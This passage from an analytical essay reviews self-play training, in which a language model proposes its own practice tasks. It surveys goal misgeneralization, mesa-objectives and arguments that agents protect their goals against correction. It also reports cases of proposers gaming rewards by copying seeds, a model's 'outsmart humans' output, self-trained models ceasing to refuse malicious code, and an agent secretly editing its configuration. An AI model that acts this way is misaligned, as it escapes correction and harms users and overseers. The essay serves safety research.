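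People can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the examples. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, such as physics or economics, the model usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics questions led to gains across the widest range of subjects. This control comes from the prompt, because the proposer's reward still depends only on difficulty and repetition.

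### Rewarding measured improvement

A more direct approach is to train the solver on the proposer's problems and check whether it gets better at the target. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* with a method called SOAR. Their targets are competition mathematics problems that a 3B model failed to solve in 128 attempts. They use half in training and keep the other half for testing.

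1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 problems, each with an answer.
2. For each set, the system trains four copies of the solver for ten steps.
3. It tests the copies on 64 of the hard training problems. The average gain in accuracy over the untrained solver is the reward for every problem in the set.
4. The solver normally returns to its earlier state. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, one of the improved copies replaces it, and the next sets have to improve on that.

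The proposer never sees the hard problems. When tested on the held-out half of the hard problems from the MATH benchmark, a solver trained only on hard problems got 9.6% right at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's practice problems to the training raised this to about 19%. Using four times as much computation on the hard problems alone added only 2.8 points. The practice problems also helped on hard questions from a different benchmark.

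Sundaram and colleagues then trained three proposers with a difficulty reward like AZR's. One of them wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any benchmark. The questions had also become much more alike. By one measure, a set of 128 questions covered about 35 distinct ideas with an untrained proposer, 32 to 35 with a SOAR proposer, and about 11 with the difficulty reward.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that is completely stuck. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 33% of SOAR's most useful problems to have fully correct answers, compared with 55% for the proposers trained on difficulty. It considered 63% of SOAR's problems well posed. This evidence comes from one 3B model on mathematics, and it would be risky to assume that longer training would still work with so many wrong answers.

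### Estimating improvement from gradients

SOAR needs many short training runs for each update to the proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces them with an estimate. For any example, the gradient of the solver's loss gives the direction in which training on that example would move the solver's weights. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the average gradient for some reference problems with known solutions. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the loss on the reference problems by about

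η⟨g, g_ref⟩

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. This number can be large just because g is large, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Imagine a solver with only two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0):

| Task | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the right direction | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
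| Large step, mostly sideways | (4, 8) | 4 | 0.45 |
| Entirely sideways | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Backwards | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

All four tasks could have a solve rate of 50%, and a difficulty reward would then score them equally. The cosine reward applies only to tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all.

The main experiment used AZR's programming tasks and a 7B coder model. The reference was 32 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions, which never appeared in the proposer's prompts. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations across runs:

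| Proposer's reward | Runs | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver's reward) | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in AZR | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. The programming gain is more convincing because it is large compared with the variation between runs. This is a little odd, since the reference problems were all mathematics. Computing the gradients slows each step, so with equal computing time the lead shrinks to about 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

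In mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than leaving the proposer unrewarded. There was only one unrewarded run, so this doesn't show that the difficulty reward is useless. But the result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training AZR's proposer added only 1.4 points overall.

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with a rebuilt version of SOAR, whose code was not public. The rebuilt version took more computing time and left the model worse at both subjects than before training. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in several ways, so it is poor evidence of how well SOAR works. It does illustrate how much computation the method needs for little feedback, since each update required 16 training runs and assigned at most four different rewards across 256 problems.

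### When relevance rewards copying

A second experiment applied gradient alignment to Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 Lean theorems, but it showed the proposer a "seed" theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient for the seed's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match that gradient is to copy the seed. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible conjectures (those the solver could sometimes prove, excluding the easiest) were near-copies of their seeds. In a check at round 39, 77.5% differed from the seed only in the names used.

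The solution was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J)

where J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. Novelty alone was not enough, since a proposer rewarded only for novelty led to fewer solved targets than one rewarded for difficulty.

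After 150 rounds, the combined reward had led to proofs of 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. This difference is tiny, and the comparison uses only one run of each. The saving in computation is more impressive, because the combined reward reached 2,010 targets with 40% less. However, the novelty factor measures only wording, so a proposer could in principle still earn reward by restating a seed in different terms.

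Copying is a risk whenever a proposer sees the material its reward is based on. Sundaram and colleagues found in early trials that a proposer given sample questions often copied them, so the team stopped providing samples. SGS does show the proposer the targets, but only ones the solver has never proved. The solver would almost always fail on an exact copy, so the copy would earn nothing.

### When conjecturing expands what can be proved

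Chen and Li (2026) ask under what conditions a proposer and solver could keep proving more theorems in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They picture all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are linked if, for any solver of the kind under study, its success rates on the two differ by at most p/2, where p is the success rate that counts as knowing a theorem.

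The solver starts with theorems whose proofs are known and trains on them until its success rate is at least p on all but a fraction ε. The proposer then moves from each theorem to a random neighbour. If the solver's success rate on the first theorem is at least p, its success rate on the neighbour is at least p/2, so a few attempts will usually produce a proof. The solver trains on the new theorems, and the cycle repeats.

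Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on the shape of the network. For any finite group of theorems, count the links from each member and find the fraction that lead out of the group. Chen and Li assume that this fraction is always at least 1/κ for some constant κ. They prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the solver knows after t rounds is then at least a constant times

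((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

which grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²). Suppose every theorem has four neighbours and no path ever loops back. More than half the links always lead outwards, so κ can be 2 and ε must be below 12.5%. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. In a simple chain of theorems, by contrast, only two links lead out of a stretch of any length, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

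Real mathematics may be closer to a set of dense clusters with few links between them. If each theorem in a cluster of 100 is linked to the other 99 and to three theorems in other clusters, a random step leaves the cluster only 3 times in 102. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. In an idealised network of this kind, it would leave the cluster about three times out of four.

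The exponential growth is little evidence that the new theorems are useful, because they could all be longer and longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li raise this problem, and they designed their improved proposer to increase variety. But their network has no targets, so a varied proposer would spread out in every direction, including many that nobody cares about. Chen and Li also assume that the proposer can always find neighbours of similar difficulty, but a language model writing variations on a theorem may not find any.

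### What people have to supply

All the methods tested here need people to say what they want, though the form and amount vary a lot:

| Method | Material from people that links practice to the target |
|---|---|
| SGS | 3,323 theorem statements without proofs, and hand-tuned instructions for the guide |
| GASP | 146 hard programming problems, selected from 601 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions |
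| SOAR | Hard mathematics problems with answers |
| CompassPlay, programming | 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions |
| CompassPlay, Lean | 3,323 theorem statements, with the solver's own proofs as references |

A person could write thirty-two worked solutions in a few days, but someone also has to notice when a proposer has found a way around the link between its tasks and the intended ones. Bailey and colleagues had to read through theorems to write good instructions for the guide. CompassPlay's near-copies had valid proofs, acceptable solve rates and high rewards, and they became obvious only when someone compared them with their seeds.

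## The argument that self-chosen goals could replace the intended ones

CompassPlay's near-copied theorems were useless as practice, but nobody found that copying had become the solver's final objective. A more serious worry is that an agent could finish training and then neglect the task people give it, in favour of goals like the ones it practised or goals it writes for itself. For this to happen, several things have to be true at once:

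1. The proposer earns reward for goals that the solver can learn from, whether or not anyone wants them reached.
2. Practice on these goals gives the solver a general ability to pursue goals.
3. After training, something other than the assigned task directs that ability. Either a taste for difficulty, novelty or control has survived from training, or the agent writes its own goals while it works.
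4. When these goals conflict with the assigned task, the agent neglects the task.
5. Tests before release do not reveal the problem.

Earlier results support the claim about the proposer's reward. Without a guide, for example, the proposer in SGS filled its theorems with extra clauses.

There is also good evidence that practice can give a solver general ability, since OpenAI's simulated robot arm completed tasks it had never practised. But ability alone doesn't make an agent disobedient, because an agent that can reach many goals can still pursue the one it is given.

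*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a world model and a reward model. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

### What happens to the proposer after training

In many of these systems, the proposer plays no part after training. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is an exception. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model supplies Voyager's curriculum and the agent stores the skills it has verified in a library. The model's weights never change, so Voyager has no separate training phase after which the proposer could be removed.

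| System | The proposer after training | What could affect later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play, PAIRED, R-Zero, Explorer-Zero | Researchers test the solver without it | Habits the solver learned |
| AMIGo | The student has an input for the teacher's goal, so a user must keep the teacher or fill that input some other way | Habits the student learned, and the teacher's goals if the user keeps it |
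| Absolute Zero | It shares its weights with the solver, so it remains in the model | Habits from either role |
| Voyager, the agents on the simulated island | It keeps writing goals while the agent works | The goals it writes |

This affects whether a preference for difficult goals could survive training. In the systems in the first two rows, only the proposer earns reward for difficulty. The solver earns reward for reaching goals, often for reaching them quickly, which if anything favours easy ones. If researchers discard the proposer, they also lose whatever it learned from its reward for difficulty.

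The idea is more plausible for Absolute Zero, because both rewards change the same weights. But the model earns the difficulty reward only when a prompt asks it to write a problem. A preference for difficulty would have to spread from those prompts to other kinds, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

The island agents spent 30 hours on goals they chose themselves, but they had no assigned task. Their behavior is therefore not evidence that agents would pursue their own goals when someone needed them to work.

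### Why a fixed reward does not settle the matter

The term "self-chosen goals" may exaggerate how much freedom these systems have, since a proposer can't change the rule that determines which goals earn reward. If it proposes bad goals, the designers can change the rule, as Bailey and colleagues did. On this view, the loop is ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, and the danger is the familiar one that the designers write a bad reward.

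Even a correct reward doesn't determine what an agent will do in situations that training never covered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

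They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. Formally, it must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must on average satisfy

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the path the agent takes. The left side is the probability of that path for an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is its probability for a "device", a policy that doesn't optimise anything, averaged over possible devices.

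Suppose a system in a corridor makes ten moves, all to the right. If it were a device that moved left or right with equal probability, this path would have a probability of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. If it were an agent equally likely to head for either end, the probability would be 50%. So the goal-directed explanation fits much better, even if the reward was in the middle of the corridor.

A second experiment is more relevant to the worry about practice goals and subgoals. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and fetching them delayed its reward. It kept pursuing a subgoal that had been useful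 in training after that subgoal stopped helping with the task.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network could contain an unintended objective. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimiser, and its "base objective" is usually the expected return. The network it produces may be another optimiser, with a "mesa-objective" that nobody wrote.

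For example, if every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The two objectives lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. By then training may be over, and the agent's actions depend on its own objective, not the base objective.

A proposer could create the same ambiguity. If every practice goal were an arrangement of objects the solver had never produced before, trying to reach the goal and trying to produce something new would earn similar rewards throughout training. The two aims would conflict when someone asked the solver to put the room back as it was yesterday.

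This is a hypothetical case, and the evidence for inner objectives is indirect. Behaviour alone can't show that a network contains an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The same behaviour can also fit more than one objective. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, though further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the first explanation.

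A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained in the usual way collected displaced coins only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got them 55.5% of the time. Even that small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can therefore succeed fairly often while having learned almost nothing about its intended goal. In the same study, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward went back for the coin where the ordinary agent got stuck, so the mistake was correctable.

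The experiments show that an agent's apparent objective can differ from its reward. But none of these agents had a proposer, so the experiments don't show that generating goals makes this more likely.

### Whether varied practice makes an agent easier to direct

Training on many goals could instead make an agent more obedient. A goal-conditioned policy earns reward only for reaching the goal in its input. After training, a person can supply their own goal through the same input. An agent trained on a single task has no such input, so changing its goal usually means training it again.

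The CoinRun experiments partly support this argument. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was far more likely to pursue displaced coins if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them throughout the level. Always moving right is a poor strategy for AMIGo's student too, because the goal tile might be on its left.

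But the variation has to separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but the coin was still always at the right-hand end. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agent still relied on location until that area was quite large.

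In a proposer-solver loop, much of the variety in the solver's practice comes from the goals the proposer sets. If those goals are too alike, as they were for the swimming worm, the practice will be too narrow.

Even varied practice goals may also share some features. For instance, a verifier must be able to check them all. Training a solver only on such goals wouldn't teach it the difference between doing what was asked and doing only the part that gets checked, and adding more goals of the same kind wouldn't help.

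An agent that pursues any goal in its input will also pursue a bad one. If another program supplies the goal, people's control over the agent depends on their control over that program.

### Whether an agent would protect the goal it was given

Some also argue that a capable agent would keep its assigned objective without help. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, argues that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions, which score how desirable each outcome is. An agent judges a possible change to its goals by its current goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) applies this to chess, where an agent whose goal is to play good chess should resist a change of goal that would lead to less chess.

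Suppose an agent wants to prove theorems that mathematicians need. It expects to prove 100 this year if it keeps its present goal, but only 20 if it develops a taste for inventing puzzles. By its present goal, the change would mean 80 fewer theorems, and the puzzles would have no value, however much the changed agent valued them. The agent would therefore have reason to treat self-made problems as practice and drop them when they stopped helping.

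Omohundro gives three exceptions:

- an agent whose utility function refers to its own stored utility function, for example one that rewards it for erasing that function;
- an agent that saves storage by deleting parts of its utility function it doesn't expect to use;
- an agent that adopts a costly desire for revenge, and lets others know, in order to deter attacks.

He considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more interesting because in that case a rational agent would deliberately change its goals, though only to serve its current ones.

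The argument that an agent has reason to protect its objective applies to whatever objective it has when it becomes able to protect one. This is desirable if that objective is the assigned task. But if the agent already valued novelty instead, it would have the same reason to protect that goal and to resist people who tried to correct it. Ordinary training changes the agent's weights whether or not its current objective favours the change, so an agent could protect its objective only if it could influence its own training.

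In the 2022 post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that an advanced agent with a fixed final goal would protect it, but sees no reason why training should produce such an agent. People plan and reason very well in pursuit of many different goals, yet their final goals often change, and they sometimes welcome the change. An AI system like this would lack the protection against goal change that Omohundro describes, but it might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, which could make it easier to correct.

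In a reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, Rob Bensinger argues that unstable goals tend to become stable. He compares an agent with changing goals to a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The woman has reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, because otherwise each keeps undoing the other's work. The two could also agree on a compromise and stick to it. The comparison shows why an agent might want stable goals, but the agent would need enough insight into itself and enough control to achieve them.

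Quintin Pope suggests in another reply that an agent's values form a distribution that depends on the situation and changes as the agent meets new ones. When its old values give no guidance in an unfamiliar area, an agent might adopt a new one and limit it so that it doesn't override the old ones. If Pope is right, a goal-generating agent might do its assigned task faithfully in familiar settings and follow its own goals in unfamiliar ones, so "replacement" is the wrong thing to look for.

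### Whether a reasoning agent might reinterpret its task

An agent built on a language model could also reach a new goal by thinking about its old one. To finish a long task, it has to keep track of why it is doing each part. For example, it might sort product reviews to find the reliable ones, which it needs in order to compare products, which a user asked it to do. Asking why is useful at each of these steps, but nothing in the method prevents the agent from also asking why it does what users ask.

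An agent's priorities may not be obvious even to the agent, because nobody wrote them down precisely. They are implicit in its weights, and several descriptions may fit its past behaviour. It might conclude that it exists to help people, or that it merely continues whatever the earlier text suggests. Omohundro's argument gives this concern some support, since he expects systems to want to clarify their goals as well as preserve them. An agent that set out to protect its goal could first examine it closely and settle on a different interpretation.

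Training partly discourages an agent from replacing its intended goal, because abandoning a long task earns no reward. But training also rewards agents for working out what a request really means, and that skill could lead them to an unwelcome interpretation. They might just as well reason their way to the intended goal and hold it more firmly. Drift of this kind doesn't require a proposer, though practice at writing goals could plausibly make it more likely.

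### The debate on open-ended systems

Many of the same arguments appear in a debate about open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels at which such a system can go wrong:

| Level | In biological evolution | In a theorem-proving loop |
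|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the designer wants | Beneficial intelligence, if evolution had a designer who wanted that | Proofs of theorems people care about |
| Explicit incentive: what the search rewards | Survival and reproduction | Difficulty for the proposer, correct proofs for the solver |
| Agent incentive: what the resulting agent pursues | Food, sex, love, knowledge | Unknown |

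The examples in the last column apply their scheme to systems like SGS. In most machine learning, the explicit incentive translates the ideal objective almost directly, but in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

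"Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI: Tensions Between Control and Creativity" illustrates its concern with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns all research and restricts what scientists share, so there is little progress. The paper leaves open how to get the benefits of the first society without the dangers. Past attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

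Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that it may be desirable for agents to depart from the incentive that produced them. Evolution selected humans only for survival and reproduction, but much of what they value, such as justice and art, came from pursuing other things. This challenges the assumption that replacing the intended goal is always bad. But people judge that departure by human values, which resulted from it. A designer who had wanted humans only to reproduce would consider it a failure, and people who build an AI system are in that designer's position.

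Hughes and colleagues hold that a superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it has to discover things that no fixed collection of data contains. They define open-endedness using ℓ(t, T), the error an observer makes when predicting the output at time T from what it has seen up to time t. A system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more always helps, meaning that for all t < t′ < T,

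E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The "noisy TV" fails the test for novelty, because an observer who has learned that it is random has nothing more to discover. A screen that keeps jumping to unrelated channels can fail the test for learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

By this standard, current goal-generating systems may be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month. Pu and colleagues' programming loop also nearly ran out of new problems.

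They discuss several dangers, including goal misgeneralization and outputs too complex for people to oversee. A system that explores all of mathematics might also spend its time on obscure theorems, and it may have no clear objective for people to adjust. They add that a system isn't learnable if people can't understand its outputs, so it isn't open-ended by the paper's definition. That gives researchers a reason to make such systems understandable, but people could still run ones that aren't.

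Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before deployment. They claim that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, and that faster output, greater novelty and greater safety aren't all possible at once. They don't prove this trade-off. They also say these systems lack a fixed objective, but the proposer-solver loops covered here have one, because people fix the rewards in advance. They are mainly concerned with language-model agents that keep adapting while they work.

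The two groups disagree less than you might expect from their papers' titles. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together, because the right safety measures may depend on a system's design. Sheth and colleagues say they don't want broad limits on development, and they accept that open-ended methods can improve safety by generating varied tests for other models. But they argue that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

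### How long a safety certificate lasts

Sheth and colleagues' most important point for goal-generating agents is that a system judged safe today may not be safe later. They define the estimated risk of an output A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is the observer's predictive model at time t. Certification fails if there are later times t′ < t* such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

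where ε is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose ε is 0.01, and a test in January puts the risk of March's output at 0.001 and the risk of June's at 0.05. A certificate based on March's output shouldn't cover June's.

This defines a failure but doesn't show that one will occur. A system could write increasingly surprising chess puzzles, satisfy both conditions for open-endedness and never harm anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their similar formula for alignment also requires some notion of human values, so it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

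The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which a certificate expires without warning. Both risk estimates use the observer's model at time t, so in the example the observer already knows in January that June's output is too risky. Covering the missing case would require a different condition, such as a low estimate in January followed by a higher one in June.

Their argument that novelty makes later outputs less probable to the observer has a smaller gap, because outputs can become more novel by the definition without becoming less probable on average. For example, suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened. If that probability is always 50%, the expected loss is 0.69. If it is 90% nine times out of ten and 0.01% otherwise, the expected loss rises to about 1.02, but the average probability also rises, to 81%.

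The practical advice doesn't depend on these formulas. A system that keeps learning or rewriting its instructions may change after it is tested, so the results may no longer describe it. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent that added instructions to its own configuration file without anyone noticing for two weeks. The advice matters less for a solver whose weights no longer change and which works without its proposer, though such a solver can still encounter situations that the tests didn't cover.

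### What would count as evidence

The argument for goal preservation is conceptual, because it describes what an agent would have reason to do if it had a settled objective. Whether trained agents have one is an empirical question. Researchers could offer an agent the chance to edit its own instructions and see whether it defends the same goal in different settings. The premises of the original argument are empirical too, except that developers decide whether an agent may write its own goals:

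| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer's reward favours learnable goals over wanted ones | Proposals become less useful for the task as the proposer's reward rises | Proposals stay useful without any added link to the task |
| The solver gains a general ability to pursue goals | It reaches kinds of goal it never practised | Its success is limited to goals like those in training |
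| A taste for difficulty, novelty or control survives training | With no practice reward, it gives up reward on an assigned task to reach difficult or new states | It takes the easy, familiar route when that works best |
| An agent that writes its own goals adds unwanted ones | Its plans contain goals that serve no part of the task | Every goal it adds can be traced to the task |
| The agent neglects its task when goals conflict | It spends limited time on its own goal and leaves the task unfinished | It drops its own goal |
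| Tests before release miss the problem | It passes at release and fails the same tests after further learning, or fails in situations they left out | Repeated and broader tests give the same result |

Researchers would also need a control agent that practises the same goals from a fixed list to find out whether generating goals causes the habits. If both agents developed the same habits, the cause would be the goals themselves or reinforcement learning in general, not having a proposer choose the goals during training.

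## Whether training on self-made tasks weakens safe behaviour

Several models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on tasks they had generated. It is much less clear that generating the tasks caused this, because the experiments had no control group trained on a fixed list of tasks. There is little evidence that any of the models acquired a new objective.

### The "uh-oh moment"

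An early warning came from the Absolute Zero run with the 8B Llama model. At step 132, apparently while acting as the proposer, the model generated a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be hard to predict. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

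The passage is less alarming when read alongside the prompt. The proposer's instructions are to write code whose output is hard to work out, and they describe the problem as an IQ test for a "test subject". Trying to outsmart whoever takes the test exaggerates that assignment but doesn't abandon it. The remark about less intelligent humans isn't in the instructions, though, so it came from the model.

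Zhao and colleagues say that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying text. They saw several instances but give no count. Without counts for the model before and after training, we cannot tell whether self-play made such text more common.

The model's reasoning could also be odd on harmless problems. Asked to predict what a short function would return for the word "cookie", it decided that one variable contained "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program, but it still gave the correct answer. Its written reasoning was therefore a poor guide to how it reached its answers, and probably even less reliable as evidence of any lasting objective it might have had.

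Behaviour would be better evidence, such as if the model kept writing puzzles that the solver never got right, even though these earn the proposer no reward. It would also be more worrying if similar remarks appeared when the model was solving problems or answering users.

### Safety tests before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They ran standard safety tests on four Qwen2.5 models from the Absolute Zero project before and after self-training, but did not test the project's Llama model.

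Each test sends the model harmful requests, and another model judges the answers. HarmBench has 400 requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has about 21,300. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code, which only the coder models received. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after self-training:

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
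|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Most drops in safe answers were between 4 and 12 percentage points, but the coder models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code. The 7B coder model refused 50 of 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

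Shao and colleagues also retrained the two 7B models for 200 steps, running HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually, so a developer who tested only early in training could miss most of the decline.

All four models started as base models, which had not been through the usual training that makes a language model a helpful and harmless assistant. They had less safety training to lose than a commercial chatbot, so the drop may not be the same size in one.

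Self-training also made the models more capable. Since a judge may count a garbled answer as safe, a model that learned to write more coherent answers could score as less safe without being more willing to help with harmful requests. This doesn't explain the RedCode-Gen results, where only a clear refusal counts as safe and useless code does not.

In AgentGen, a language model invents environments and planning tasks, and an agent trains on them. Shao and colleagues tested a 70B Llama model that had already been trained as an assistant before its AgentGen training. Like the base models, it became less safe, as measured by Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tests for agents.

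They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate computer programs. A curriculum generator sets its tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. After self-training, SEAgent completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 cases from the RiOSWorld benchmark, up from 39.5%. It had refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after self-training it went ahead. Its unsafe rate on phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though these figures are rough because each category has only about 14 cases. It became safer in one category, which involved CAPTCHA tests.

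Some of SEAgent's increase may come from skill, because an agent that uses software better will also complete more harmful tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in the image editor GIMP rose from 23.1% to 42.3%. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rated SEAgent as more likely to intend something unsafe in most categories, whether or not it succeeded.

### Whether self-chosen tasks are to blame

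Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the 7B coder model. They inspected the problems and solutions from self-play and found ordinary programming tasks with nothing explicitly harmful in them. They then collected the problems that the model had solved correctly and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions, using supervised fine-tuning, which involves no rewards.

| Training | Safe answers on HarmBench |
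|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| Self-play | 63.5% |
| Imitating solutions from self-play | 52.25% |

Training by imitation reduced safety by 18.25 points, more than two and a half times the drop from self-play. The model trained by imitation was never rewarded for proposing hard problems, so safety can fall even when a model hasn't learned to prefer difficulty.

Shao and colleagues suggest that pressure to get better at the task may be the main cause. However, the experiment changed the training method and kept the tasks the same, so it doesn't show whether human-written tasks would have done less damage.

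There is reason to think that human-written tasks would also weaken safe behaviour somewhat. Shao and colleagues point to earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In one of their own experiments, a program used human-written programming problems to search for the best way to combine several calls to a 72B model, without changing any weights. The resulting method, which generated three answers and selected one, cut refusals on RedCode-Gen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, including detailed malware.

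Much of the loss in Absolute Zero could therefore come from training a model to complete tasks, whoever chose them. To find out, researchers could train three copies of the same model for the same number of steps:

| Copy | Problems it solves | Does it learn to propose? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Its own | Yes |
| Replay | The self-play copy's problems, in the same order | No |
| Human tasks | Human-written problems of similar difficulty | No |

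If all three copies lost about the same number of refusals, self-chosen tasks would not be the cause. If the replay copy lost more than the human-tasks copy, something about the content of self-made problems would be harmful. If the self-play copy lost more than the replay copy, learning to propose tasks would be the likely cause.

The researchers would need several runs of each. They should also compare copies that have improved by the same amount, because a copy that learned more might refuse fewer requests for that reason alone.

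It would take much less work to run the same safety tests, as a rough first check, on the two existing models that started from the same model as the 7B coder but trained on human-written problems. Their training also differed in other ways that could explain a different drop in safety, so a similar drop would be more informative.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent's behaviour can also change without new training, when it saves notes or rewrites its own instructions. Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent, built on a 480B model, that saved strategies from 50 real software problems. The agent refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen requests without these notes and 54.4% with them.

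Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this more widely. Their agents practised harmless web or household tasks and saved notes on what worked. They then received harmful requests and could look up relevant notes. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser:

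| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

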